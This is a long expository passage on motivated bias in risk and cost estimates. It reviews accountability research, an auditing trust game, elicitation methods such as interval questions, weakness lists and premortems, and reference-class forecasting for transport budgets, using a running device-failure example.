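This explains most of the pattern. A voter who predicts disaster under a rival candidate may be expressing support more than making a forecast, and even a small reward for accuracy makes that costly. Someone with a poor test score can try harder to remember it. In the first three shock experiments, however, the image was gone, and trying harder could not bring it back. The company-sale agents could still have improved their answers, but they had already built a case for one side and probably saw nothing to correct.

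The explanation is partly a guess, because none of these experiments measured sincerity directly. A researcher could test sincerity more directly by varying when people learn about the payment for accuracy. If the engineer has already studied the evidence and raises the estimate from 4% to 9% within a minute of hearing about the reward, the 4% was probably insincere. If the reward works only when the engineer hears about it before opening the files, it has probably changed how they read them.

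A company that pays for effort should care what kind of effort it gets. The students in the saliva experiment who repeated their unwelcome test worked harder than the others. Similarly, an engineer with a bonus for accuracy might spend another week looking for reasons to exclude the old factory's failures. It would be better to pay for work that could count against the release as easily as for it, such as testing another batch of devices and reporting every result.

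The wider evidence that Healy surveys is also mixed. Payment tends to make people try harder and answer less erratically, but they still make errors of reasoning. In one comparison, when people weren't paid for accuracy, the probabilities they gave to an event and its opposite were more likely to add up to 100%. One argument for paying is that some people, such as salespeople, want to seem more confident than they are. An argument against it is that most people already dislike lying, and a complicated payment may weaken their motive to be honest by turning their answer into a bet.

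### Answering to someone

A reviewer can hold the engineer to account without waiting for a failure, by asking on the day of the estimate which launches went into the failure rate and why. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the standard review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully, and that thinking more carefully doesn't always lead to better judgement.

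When people have to justify an estimate and know what their audience wants, the easiest way to prepare is to move towards that view. An engineer presenting a risk estimate to a manager eager to launch will find 4% easier to defend than 10%. If people don't know what the audience thinks, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, which can lead them to look for weaknesses in their own argument.

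People who learn before forming a judgement that they will have to justify it tend to consider the evidence more evenly, while those who learn afterwards tend to spend the extra effort defending what they have already said. This fits the lawsuit experiments, in which the bias seemed to arise while people were reading the testimony.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between holding people accountable for how they reach a judgement and for how it turns out. People who expect to be judged by results may stick to a failing decision in the hope of being proved right. Those who have to explain how they reached a judgement have more reason to examine it. Scoring rules hold people accountable for outcomes, since they charge an honest engineer $810,000 for a failure that the engineer had correctly given a one in ten chance. That unfairness averages out over hundreds of estimates, but not over one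 or two.

Careful thinking can backfire when people don't know which evidence matters. People held accountable for their judgments sometimes let irrelevant details influence them, to show that they have considered everything. An engineer who expects questions about a device's colour and packaging might give those details weight and rely less on the test results. Lerner and Tetlock therefore add that the audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and entitled to ask for reasons.

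These conditions are hard to meet inside a company. The engineer usually knows that the company wants to sell the device, even if the reviewer has said nothing. A reviewer could make their own view harder to guess by sometimes challenging favourable estimates and sometimes challenging unfavourable ones. They could also ask the engineer to state in writing which evidence will be used before anyone calculates a failure rate.

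### Group pressure in an auditing game

Ronald King tested a rougher kind of accountability in response to the claim by Max Bazerman and others that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to remain objective about their clients. In King (2000), *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, 44 pairs of business students played managers and auditors, though the instructions avoided those words. In each round, the manager chose to steal about 48%, 70% or 88% of an investor's money, and the auditor guessed which. If the auditor guessed a higher percentage, the audit was more expensive and more likely to catch the theft. The auditors did best by guessing correctly, but they did not learn what their managers had stolen until after 18 or 19 rounds.

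King let some managers build a reputation in five practice rounds, where stealing less cost them nothing, and later send messages promising to take the smallest amount. King also made some auditors into a team, with name tags, a team name and a shared quiz. These auditors knew that King would post the name of whoever ran up the largest damages for missed theft. The money at stake was the same for everyone.

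| Share of decisions | Auditor expected least theft | Manager stole least | Auditor expected most theft | Manager stole most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 42% | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| Managers could signal | 68% | 24% | 21% | 62% |
| Auditors in a team | 31% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 25% | 37% | 51% |

Managers' empty promises raised the share of decisions in which auditors trusted them from 42% to 68%, and the managers took advantage by stealing more. Adding the team lowered trust to 48%. King concludes that group pressure neutralised the bias.

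"Neutralised" here means only that trust returned to about its level without promises or a team. At that level, auditors still expected the least theft nearly twice as often as managers chose it. When auditors had a team but managers couldn't send signals, the auditors became too suspicious, expecting the most theft in 49% of decisions when managers chose it in 34%. The threat of public embarrassment seems to have given auditors an incentive in the other direction, pushing their guesses towards caution whether or not caution was right.

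Each setting also had only 11 auditors, who made about 18 decisions each. King's main tests treat those decisions as separate observations, although he reports that counting each person once gives the same pattern with less certainty. The bias also differs from the engineer's, because these auditors gained nothing by trusting a dishonest manager and may simply have believed a promise they should have ignored.

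Still, the two pressures did partly offset each other, and a company could use that deliberately. Publicly naming engineers whose devices fail after a low estimate would give them a reason to report higher figures. But the company would have to match that pressure closely to the pressure to release, whose strength it doesn't know, and an engineer who fears being named may write 15% while believing 10%. To give the engineer a reason to report 10%, the company would also have to name people whose estimates were too high. It can identify them only by releasing some of the devices they warned about or testing those devices in some other way.

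## Choosing the form of the question

A company can also change how it asks for an estimate, which costs much less than fines or bonuses. An interviewer has to decide how to define the event, whether to split it into parts, whether to ask for probabilities or values, what to ask first, and how to challenge the answer. Most formats researchers have tested widen people's ranges but don't move their best guess. The main exception is asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case. This greatly reduced motivated bias in one experiment with litigants, though later results are mixed.

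### Fixing the definition and the limit first

The interviewer should start with a definition that passes the clairvoyant test. In the release case, "a serious failure in the first year" could become "the share of the first 1,000 units sold that catch fire, injure someone or permanently stop working within 12 months of delivery, whoever made the faulty part". The phrase "whoever made the faulty part" stops anyone from later excluding battery fires as the supplier's problem. The new definition is also a failure rate, which the company can measure after a year.

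The company should write down its limit at the same time, including which figure the limit applies to. "Release if the failure rate is below 5%" is too vague, because the best guess can be below 5% while the top of the range is above it. If nobody has chosen the figure before the estimates are made, the people who want the release can choose whichever one allows it.

The evidence for fixing these things early is indirect. Oostrom found that sponsorship had a smaller effect on preregistered drug trials, and the lawsuit experiments suggest that judgements are partly protected from bias if people make them before they have a stake in the outcome. None of this research tested a release limit. But fixing these things early takes little effort and makes later changes visible.

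A company can still cheat by wording the limit vaguely and interpreting it afterwards. If the limit is "no significant increase in failures over comparable devices", people can argue about what "significant" and "comparable" mean once they know the failure rate. The company can also set the limit after its engineers have seen early test results, so the date on the document doesn't show that the limit was chosen without knowledge of them. Someone outside the project should keep a copy of the definition and the limit, along with a list of the results that existed when the company set them.

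### Splitting the event into parts

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend breaking an event into parts to counter wishful thinking and undue caution. An engineer who wants an answer of 4% then has to justify several specific numbers, and test data may contradict some of them. They also cite the psychologist Donald MacGregor's advice to split an estimate when the total is very uncertain, and to split it in more than one way.

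Splitting a question into parts can introduce new errors. Suppose a unit fails seriously only if its battery overheats and a cut-off circuit then doesn't work. The engineer gives each of these a 20% chance and multiplies them to get 4%. This is correct only if the two faults are independent. If heat damages the circuit, the chance that it fails in an overheated unit might be 50%, and the answer becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Both of the engineer's numbers could be accurate, since the circuit may well fail 20% of the time overall. The interviewer should have asked how often the circuit fails when the battery has overheated.

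An engineer who adds up separate causes can leave some out. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that experts, like everyone else, think of only a small share of the possible explanations and are too confident that their list is complete. If the engineer gives 2% to the battery, 1% to the charger and 1% to the screen, the total is 4%, but it includes nothing for causes that nobody has thought of.

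The number of categories also matters, because people tend to give similar probabilities to every category on a list. If the form lists only "serious failure" and "no serious failure", this tendency pulls both answers towards 50%. If it lists "no fault", "cosmetic fault", "minor fault", "repairable fault" and "serious failure", the tendency pulls each answer towards 20%. An engineer who understood this could lower the figure for serious failure by splitting the less serious outcomes into more categories. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest asking people to rank the outcomes first and then say how many times more likely one is than another.

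Having someone else do a second breakdown makes it easier to spot a favourable choice of categories. If the chain of faults gives 4% and a list of causes gives 10%, one of them has left something out, and the engineer should have to explain the difference before anyone averages the two estimates.

### Asking for probabilities at given values

An interviewer can name a probability and ask for a value ("What failure rate are you 95% sure the device will stay below?") or name a value and ask for a probability ("What is the chance that more than 5% of units will fail?"). Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two comparisons of these methods, by Seaver and colleagues and by Ali Abbas and colleagues (2008). Both found less overconfidence when the interviewer named the values, though the advantage in the study by Abbas and colleagues was consistent but small.

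Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that people can be fairly realistic when they judge probabilities but extremely overconfident when they produce ranges. Their proposed explanation is that people treat the few cases they can recall as representative of the rest.

Suppose the engineer remembers the failure rates of five similar devices that are effectively a random sample. The share of the five with a failure rate above 5% will, on average, roughly match the share among all such devices, although it may be far off in any one case. But if the engineer uses the lowest and highest of the five rates as a range, the next device's rate will fall inside it only two-thirds of the time. (The next rate is equally likely to hold any of the six ranks, and it falls outside the range if it is the lowest or the highest.) An engineer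 who felt 90% sure of that range would be overconfident even with no stake in the answer.

This explanation relies on the engineer remembering a fair sample. If the engineer mostly remembers launches that went well, the answer will be too low whichever way the interviewer asks.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, took the idea further by dividing the whole range of possible outcomes into intervals and asking people to give each interval a probability. The 90% ranges calculated from these answers were wider than the ranges people gave directly, and they contained the right answer more often. People who had used the method also seemed to consider a broader range of values when they later answered ordinary questions.

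Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself was the cause. Someone given eight boxes may feel obliged to put something in each, even if they think some of the outcomes are impossible. That would widen the range calculated from their answers without making them any less sure.

To check, Hu and Simmons ran ten experiments in which everyone gave a best guess and then answered the same questions about their confidence in it, but only a randomly chosen group filled in the boxes. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They then rated their confidence, gave the probability that their guess was within five points, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that paid 40 cents if they were right.

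Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier finding, but filling in the boxes usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. It didn't matter whether people gave their best guess before or after filling in the boxes. Spreading probabilities around a favourite answer seems to have reinforced people's belief in it. In a separate study, they also failed to reproduce the benefit for later questions.

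The football experiment also casts doubt on ranges as a measure of confidence. People's confidence ratings and stated probabilities had a modest correlation of 0.28 with their willingness to bet. The width of the 90% range had almost no correlation with it (−0.05 when people gave the range directly and −0.11 when the researchers calculated it from the boxes). So an engineer who enters a wide range on a form may be just as sure of the best guess as before, and just as ready to act on it.

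In *more-or-less elicitation*, people make a series of choices on a computer instead of giving numbers directly, and the computer builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* reports four experiments that compared this method with eight ways of asking for values directly. The method greatly reduced overconfidence. It also produced more accurate best guesses, which is unusual among these formats. The experiments covered visual judgements, factual questions and a forecast, but didn't test whether the method would help someone who wanted a particular answer.

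The values an interviewer chooses can influence the result. Asking about failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% suggests that the true rate is around there, while asking about 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% suggests a much higher one. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that even the spacing of the values is likely to affect the answers. If the interviewer asks only about the 5% limit, the engineer can see which answer will allow the release. It is better to ask about several values on both sides of the limit, in a mixed order, and check whether the answers are consistent.

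### Asking for extremes before the best guess

People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt therefore advise interviewers to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first.

Asking for the two ends of a range separately also seems to help. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. According to an essay on overconfidence that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, ranges stated in one step contained the answer only 39% of the time. When people gave the lower and upper limits as separate judgements, the figure was 57%, so the ranges were still much too narrow. Soll and Klayman thought that considering each end separately makes people search their memory twice.

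Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, had experts state their own confidence level. In the usual three-point question, the interviewer sets a confidence level, such as 80%, and the expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess to match. In the four-step question, the expert gives realistic low and high values and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the truth.

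Asking for confidence last helps because people are more realistic when they judge a finished range than when they produce a range to match a set confidence level. In an experiment by Karl Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*), people gave ranges that were supposed to have a 90% chance of containing a quantity such as the population of Spain. When the researchers asked them afterwards how often their ranges would be right, the same people gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

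Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested 79 experts in three studies. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, much better than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggest that the four-step question works better than the three-point one. The estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

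In the release case, suppose the engineer answers the four questions like this: the failure rate could realistically be as low as 6%, it could be as high as 16%, the best guess is 10%, and the engineer is 60% sure that the range is right. To turn this into a 90% range, the interviewer stretches each side by 90/60, or 1.5:

low end = 10% − 1.5 × (10% − 6%) = 4%

high end = 10% + 1.5 × (16% − 10%) = 19%

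The best guess is still 10%, because the calculation uses it as a fixed point. If a stake has already moved the best guess, the four-step question will build a wider range around the wrong number. Here is the same engineer beside one who wants the release and has talked every figure down by 60%:

| | Engineer without a stake | Engineer who wants the release |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high values | 6% and 16% | 2.4% and 6.4% |
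| Best guess | 10% | 4% |
| Confidence in the range | 60% | 60% |
| Rescaled 90% range | 4% to 19% | 1.6% to 7.6% |
| Best guess after rescaling | 10% | 4% |

The second engineer's range is now wider, but it still doesn't include 10%. If the company applies its limit to the best guess, it will release the device. Rescaling also lowers the bottom of the first engineer's range from above the 5% limit to 4%, so a manager can now say that a rate below the limit is "within the engineer's range".

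Stretching both sides by 1.5 is only a convention. If the engineer's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, going from 60% to 90% would mean stretching by about 1.95, and the range would be 2% to 22%. The right factor probably varies by person and by question. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's view that this kind of overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical correction will fix consistently.

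The last step is also the easiest to abuse. Suppose the company requires the top of the 90% range to be below 5%. An engineer who gives a range of 3% to 4.8% can avoid having it stretched by claiming to be 90% sure of it. Nobody can show from one device that the engineer should have said 60%, so the company needs a record of how often that engineer's ranges have been right.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

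To reduce an error of direction, an interviewer has to get the engineer to consider evidence against the preferred answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less overconfident when they wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave new evidence to people with strong views on capital punishment. Telling people to consider the opposite eliminated their tendency to interpret the evidence in their own favour, but telling them to be fair and impartial did not.

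In a 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried this with 49 pairs of business students, who argued the motorcycle case as litigants for points towards their grade. After reading the file, half of the students learned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and that the judge's ruling then surprises them. Those students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award.

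| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This effect is much larger than any other format had on people with a stake, and it changed what people did as well as what they wrote. Warnings alone had not reduced the bias in the same case. The list may work because it gives people something specific to do with evidence they would otherwise skip.

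The gap closed only on average, and individual pairs still disagreed a great deal. The standard errors imply that the gap between the two predictions had a standard deviation of about $29,000 among pairs who listed weaknesses and $20,000 among the others. But in the pairs who listed weaknesses, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to predict the higher award. This is what we would expect if the list removed a directional error and left other errors alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the predictions were more accurate, because both sides could have moved towards the same wrong figure.

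The instructions may also have helped reduce the bias. They told plaintiffs that the award is often lower than they expect, and told defendants the reverse, so everyone knew which way to adjust their estimates. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the students also read that plaintiffs' figures in this case are typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Participants who knew both the direction and the size of the usual bias could have corrected for it without thinking hard about the weaknesses in their case. Someone interviewing an engineer will rarely know the size of the bias.

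Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students at twelve American law schools. Each student acted as a lawyer for one side, and the researchers removed a sentence from the instructions that they thought was too suggestive. They also asked separately what the judge would award and what settlement the student personally considered fair, whatever the judge decided. They adjusted the judge's award for inflation, to $45,840, and the most accurate predictions could win gift cards worth up to $100.

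| Plaintiffs' lawyers' average minus defendants' lawyers' | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The list seems to have removed the bias from predictions of the judge's award, although the bias was smaller to begin with than in 1997. The gap without the list was $8,172, which would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Judging by the standard errors, the change to −$3,065 with the list would arise by chance roughly as often. So the later study supports the earlier one, but not strongly.

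The list made almost no difference to what students considered fair. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that judgements of fairness may need a different exercise, such as describing the dispute from the opponent's point of view, but they didn't test one. If the same is true of engineers, listing weaknesses might move an estimate from 4% towards 10% but have no effect on the argument that 12% is an acceptable failure rate. This is another reason to set the limit before the interview, since an interviewer probably can't correct a biased view of it later.

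In the least encouraging result, reported by Stark and Milyavsky, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that a similar prompt didn't reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers with real cases. They suggested that people with more invested in a real outcome may resist such exercises more. If they're right, the method works least well on the people a company most needs it for. An engineer who has spent a year on a device is probably more like those lawyers than like a student who first saw the case an hour ago.

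Seven of the law students listed no weaknesses despite the instruction, though Stark and Milyavsky thought that most of the others took the task seriously. People can also resist by giving token objections. An engineer could write "our sample is small" or "users may drop the device", which are true of almost any product and admit nothing specific about this one. A much more useful answer would be "I left out the eight devices from the old factory, and two of them failed".

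An interviewer can find out which objections matter by asking how much each would change the estimate if it were correct. Including the old factory's devices, for example, raises the rate from about 4.5% to 10%. If the engineer can't say how much any objection would change the estimate, or if all of them together would change it by only half a percentage point, listing them has probably not tested the estimate.

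The exercise can also bias an estimate that was fair to begin with. An engineer whose fair estimate of a risk was 10% might raise it to 14% after spending half an hour on everything that could go wrong. In the lawsuit, both sides listed weaknesses, so their adjustments went in opposite directions. If a company interviews only the people who want a release, the adjustments all go in the same direction. The company should record the estimate before and after the list and later check which was closer.

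### Imagining that the device has failed

The interviewer can also ask the engineer to suppose that the failure has already happened: "It is a year from now, and 25% of the units have failed. Write down why." The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this exercise in 2007 as the *premortem*. Part of its appeal to companies is that engineers can raise problems with a launch plan with less risk of looking disloyal. Everyone in a premortem has to explain a failure, so the most helpful answer is a convincing cause.

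A premortem differs slightly from listing weaknesses because the engineer imagines a sequence of events that leads to a bad result, rather than looking for flaws in the argument for 4%. The engineer might recall, for instance, that the supplier still has cells from the old factory in stock, and realise that excluding that factory's failures was a mistake.

There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. But a longer list doesn't necessarily contain better reasons or lead to better estimates. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that people who imagined that a plan for a flu epidemic had failed lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it in other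 ways. This shows that the exercise lowers confidence, but if the plan was good, it may have lowered their confidence too much.

A vivid story can itself distort an estimate, because people overstate the probability of events that come easily to mind. After spending ten minutes describing a battery fire, the engineer may give it more weight than the test data justify. One precaution is to also ask for the opposite story, in which only 1% of units fail. But an engineer who wants the release has probably rehearsed that story for months, so the engineer may still not weigh the two equally.

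An engineer can answer a request for a failure story without casting doubt on the estimate, by blaming an earthquake, customers who ignore the manual, or a fault that the company has already fixed. The interviewer should ask for causes that fall within the written definition and nobody has yet ruled out. For each one, the engineer should give a probability and name a test that could detect it. For example, a story about old cells in the supplier's warehouse leads to an inspection, and the result of the inspection doesn't depend on how the engineer felt while writing the story.

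### Bets on either side of the median

Once the engineer has given a median, the value that the failure rate is equally likely to be above or below, the interviewer can check it with a hypothetical bet. Suppose the engineer says 4%. The interviewer offers a choice between $100 if the rate is above 4% and $100 if it is below. If 4% is the median, the engineer shouldn't care which bet they get. If the engineer prefers the first bet, the interviewer raises the figure to 6% and keeps adjusting it until the engineer has no preference.

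Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that most experts strongly prefer one side of the bet when first asked, and are then easily persuaded to move their median. They recommend such bets to counter both wishful thinking and undue caution. They are experienced practitioners, but they give no data on how far the medians moved or whether the new medians were more accurate.

The bet can reveal that an engineer never properly compared their figure with their beliefs. Someone who wrote 4% because it sounded reasonable may find, when they imagine collecting the money, that they would rather bet on a higher rate. The bet helps much less when an engineer has sincerely come to believe 4%, because they will be indifferent at that rate. An engineer who privately believes 10% but wants the release can claim to be indifferent at 4%, since they can't lose money on a hypothetical bet.

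Real money would discourage false answers, but the engineer's other stakes would then affect the choice. Suppose a high failure rate would cost the engineer a $5,000 bonus. A bet that pays when the rate is high would insure against that loss, so the engineer might choose it even while believing that a low rate is more likely. The interviewer would then wrongly conclude that the median is too low and raise it. With a hypothetical bet, the interviewer can ask the engineer to ignore the bonus but can't check whether the engineer has done so.

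## Using past cases and several estimators

Asking the engineer a better question rarely changes their best guess. A company that distrusts the guess can correct it using the results of similar past cases, a method called reference-class forecasting. British transport budgets came much closer to final costs after the government required this method, although the planners' own estimates may have stayed as low as before. If there are no similar cases, the company can average several people's estimates. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from person to person, but not any bias they share.

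### From past overruns to a correction

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't used that knowledge in the first estimate.

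Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story and turns its lesson into three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. Suppose a city expects a new bridge to cost $100 million. It finds ten comparable bridges and sorts them by overrun:

| Past bridge | Estimate, $ million | Final cost, $ million | Overrun |
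|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | −5% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| C | 60 | 63 | 5% |
| D | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| E | 80 | 96 | 20% |
| F | 120 | 150 | 25% |
| G | 40 | 54 | 35% |
| H | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| I | 50 | 90 | 80% |
| J | 30 | 66 | 120% |

The city then plots the share of bridges whose overrun stayed within each percentage. It decides what chance of an overrun it can accept and reads from the plot the uplift, which is the percentage to add to its own estimate.

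| Uplift | Past bridges it would have covered | Budget for the new bridge | Chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 of 10 | $120 million | 55% |
| 50% | 8 of 10 | $150 million | 27% |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | $180 million | 18% |

The last column is slightly worse than the count of past bridges suggests. If the new bridge resembles the others, its overrun is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 gaps around the ten sorted figures. Three of those gaps lie above 50%, so the chance is 3 in 11, or 27%. With hundreds of past cases, this difference becomes negligible. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian dam, used 274 hydroelectric projects and found that a planner would have had to add 104% to the estimate to be 80% sure of staying within budget.

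The same report says that a government with many projects can budget each one at the 50% level, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. That doesn't work when a few projects have huge overruns. If the city had budgeted $120 million for each of ten bridges estimated at $100 million, the overruns in the table would have brought its spending to $1,340 million, against a total budget of $1,200 million.

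The third step lets the city adjust for what is special about its own bridge. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends making an intuitive forecast and then moving it towards the average of the class. One way to do this is

corrected overrun = class average + r × (planner's forecast − class average)

where r is the correlation between such forecasts and actual results in the past. The ten bridges overran by 34% on average. If the planner expects 4% and r is 0.2, the corrected figure is 34% + 0.2 × (4% − 34%) = 28%. A planner who wants the bridge could claim that r is 0.9 and get 7%. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can bring the original bias back, and allows them only on strong evidence that a project really is better or worse than past ones.

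### Why public works cost more than planned

The main evidence on overruns comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. It used estimates made at the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Overruns averaged 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Flyvbjerg reported in a later paper that the accuracy of cost estimates had not improved in 70 years.

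Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained the low estimates. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, and that forecasters should learn from them. Promoters gain from low estimates, which help them win approval. The planning scholar Martin Wachs had already found deliberate deception in a small number of urban rail projects. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof, which they said would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

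Comparing roads with rail is a better test of motive, because the incentive to underestimate costs also differs between them. In the United States, states receive most highway money by formula, so they gain little from a low estimate. Rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often need approval by vote, which a low estimate can help secure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this may explain the smaller overruns on roads, but they call it speculation. Tunnels and railways are also harder to build, which could explain some of the difference.

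Project promoters answer that projects change during construction. While Los Angeles's Blue Line was being built, for example, the authorities added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the final cost was for a different railway from the one originally planned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they know they will need, then add it bit by bit. Both things happen, and you can't tell from a project's final cost which one did. Either way, a city that wants to know what it will eventually pay should count the additions.

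Researchers can study only projects whose estimates and final costs they can find, and these may not be typical. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues couldn't find an estimate from the date of the decision, they usually had to use a later one, which would make the overrun look smaller. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mixed evidence that optimism causes overruns, with some studies finding pessimism instead. Peter Love and other critics attribute overruns mainly to complexity and uncertainty.

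Selection can also produce overruns without anyone lying, as when a client always takes the lowest bid. The transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau applied this argument to transport projects in 2013. Suppose every project on a ministry's list will cost $100 million, and honest planners are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. If the ministry builds only the projects with estimates below $100 million, every project it builds will overrun by 25%. Errors of about 31% in each direction would be enough to produce the average rail overrun. The overruns would continue for 70 years, because the ministry would keep choosing projects whose costs it had underestimated. This weakens the argument that honest forecasters would have learned from their errors.

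The overruns could also come from distorted estimates that the forecasters sincerely believed, a possibility that Flyvbjerg's choice between innocent optimism and lying tends to hide. Critics assume a cause without evidence, and so do others. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study that found no optimism bias and then attributed the errors to deliberate misreporting.

### The Treasury's uplifts

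A government can correct its budgets without settling this dispute. In 2002 the British Treasury commissioned a review of 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years, which had overrun by 38% on average. The next year the Treasury told planners to add an explicit allowance for optimism. For standard civil engineering, the allowance started at 44%, and planners could reduce it to as little as 3% by showing that they had dealt with the causes of overruns. For non-standard work, the range was 66% to 6%.

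In 2004 the Department for Transport adopted uplifts based on Flyvbjerg's data. To have an even chance of staying within budget, a planner had to add 15% to the estimate for a road and 40% for a railway. To reduce the chance of overrunning to 10%, the planner had to add 68% for a railway.

The range in the Treasury's guidance gives a motivated planner a lot of room to lower an estimate. An estimate of £100 million for a standard project is first raised to £144 million, but the planner can get that down to as little as £103 million by persuading the reviewers that the risks are under control. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), planners may also consider reducing an uplift based on a capability assessment. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that there is no statistical basis for deciding how large a reduction a given amount of risk management justifies.

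*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) checked whether the policy worked. It collected data on 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, and on 68 American ones whose planners had relied on computer simulations of cost instead.

| | British projects | American projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
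| Share that did | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |
| Largest overrun | 176% | 127% |

The average British overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in the Treasury's earlier review. Park concludes that the method worked as promised. But the earlier review covered large public projects of all kinds, while 35 of her 39 British projects were roads, which already overran less than other transport projects in the 2002 data. She also measured only cost increases after a project had been fully designed, and notes that much of the increase happens before then. Her data exclude projects that the government cancelled.

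Roads in the 2002 data cost 1.204 times their estimates on average. If planners had kept estimating the same way and the department had added 15% to each estimate, the average overrun would have been 1.204/1.15 − 1, or 4.7%. Park's British roads also overran by 4.7%. The match is partly luck, since an average from 35 such varied projects could easily be seven points off. Still, the improvement is about what a flat 15% uplift would produce without any planner becoming more accurate, which suggests that planners did not cut their estimates to cancel the uplift.

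The final costs of individual British projects still varied widely, from 58% below budget to 176% above it, because a single uplift raises every estimate by the same proportion, whether the project is good or bad. A generous budget can also raise costs if managers spend whatever they have.

Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favoured reference-class forecasting. But in a multi-billion-kroner Danish project, Tim Themsen found that it did not improve the cost estimates, because people with a stake in the project still made the choices that went into them. A study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

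### How the owner can bend the method

Whoever chooses the past cases can change the estimate. If the city's planners drop bridges I and J as "not comparable", the uplift needed to cover the overruns on at least 80% of the bridges in the class falls from 50% to 35%, and the budget falls from $150 million to $135 million. The choice is hard even for an honest planner, because a broad class mixes very different projects and a narrow one leaves too few to count. It is safer for someone outside the project to write down the criteria, using only features known when each bridge was approved, before looking up the overruns. In the release case, that person would have to decide whether devices from the old factory belong in the class before learning that two of them failed.

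A sponsor can also lower the estimate before the uplift is applied. If the city adds 50% to each estimate and rejects any total above $120 million, a sponsor who believes a bridge will cost $100 million can write $80 million. When the bridge is finished, its larger overrun enters the reference class and raises the uplift for the next sponsor, who then has a reason to write an even lower figure.

Kahneman told Park that the method could reduce deliberate misreporting as well as honest optimism if an independent agency did the checking. Park reports that Flyvbjerg was more doubtful about cases where political pressure is the main cause of the error. The method limits what a dishonest sponsor can do only if the sponsor controls neither the reference class nor the starting figure.

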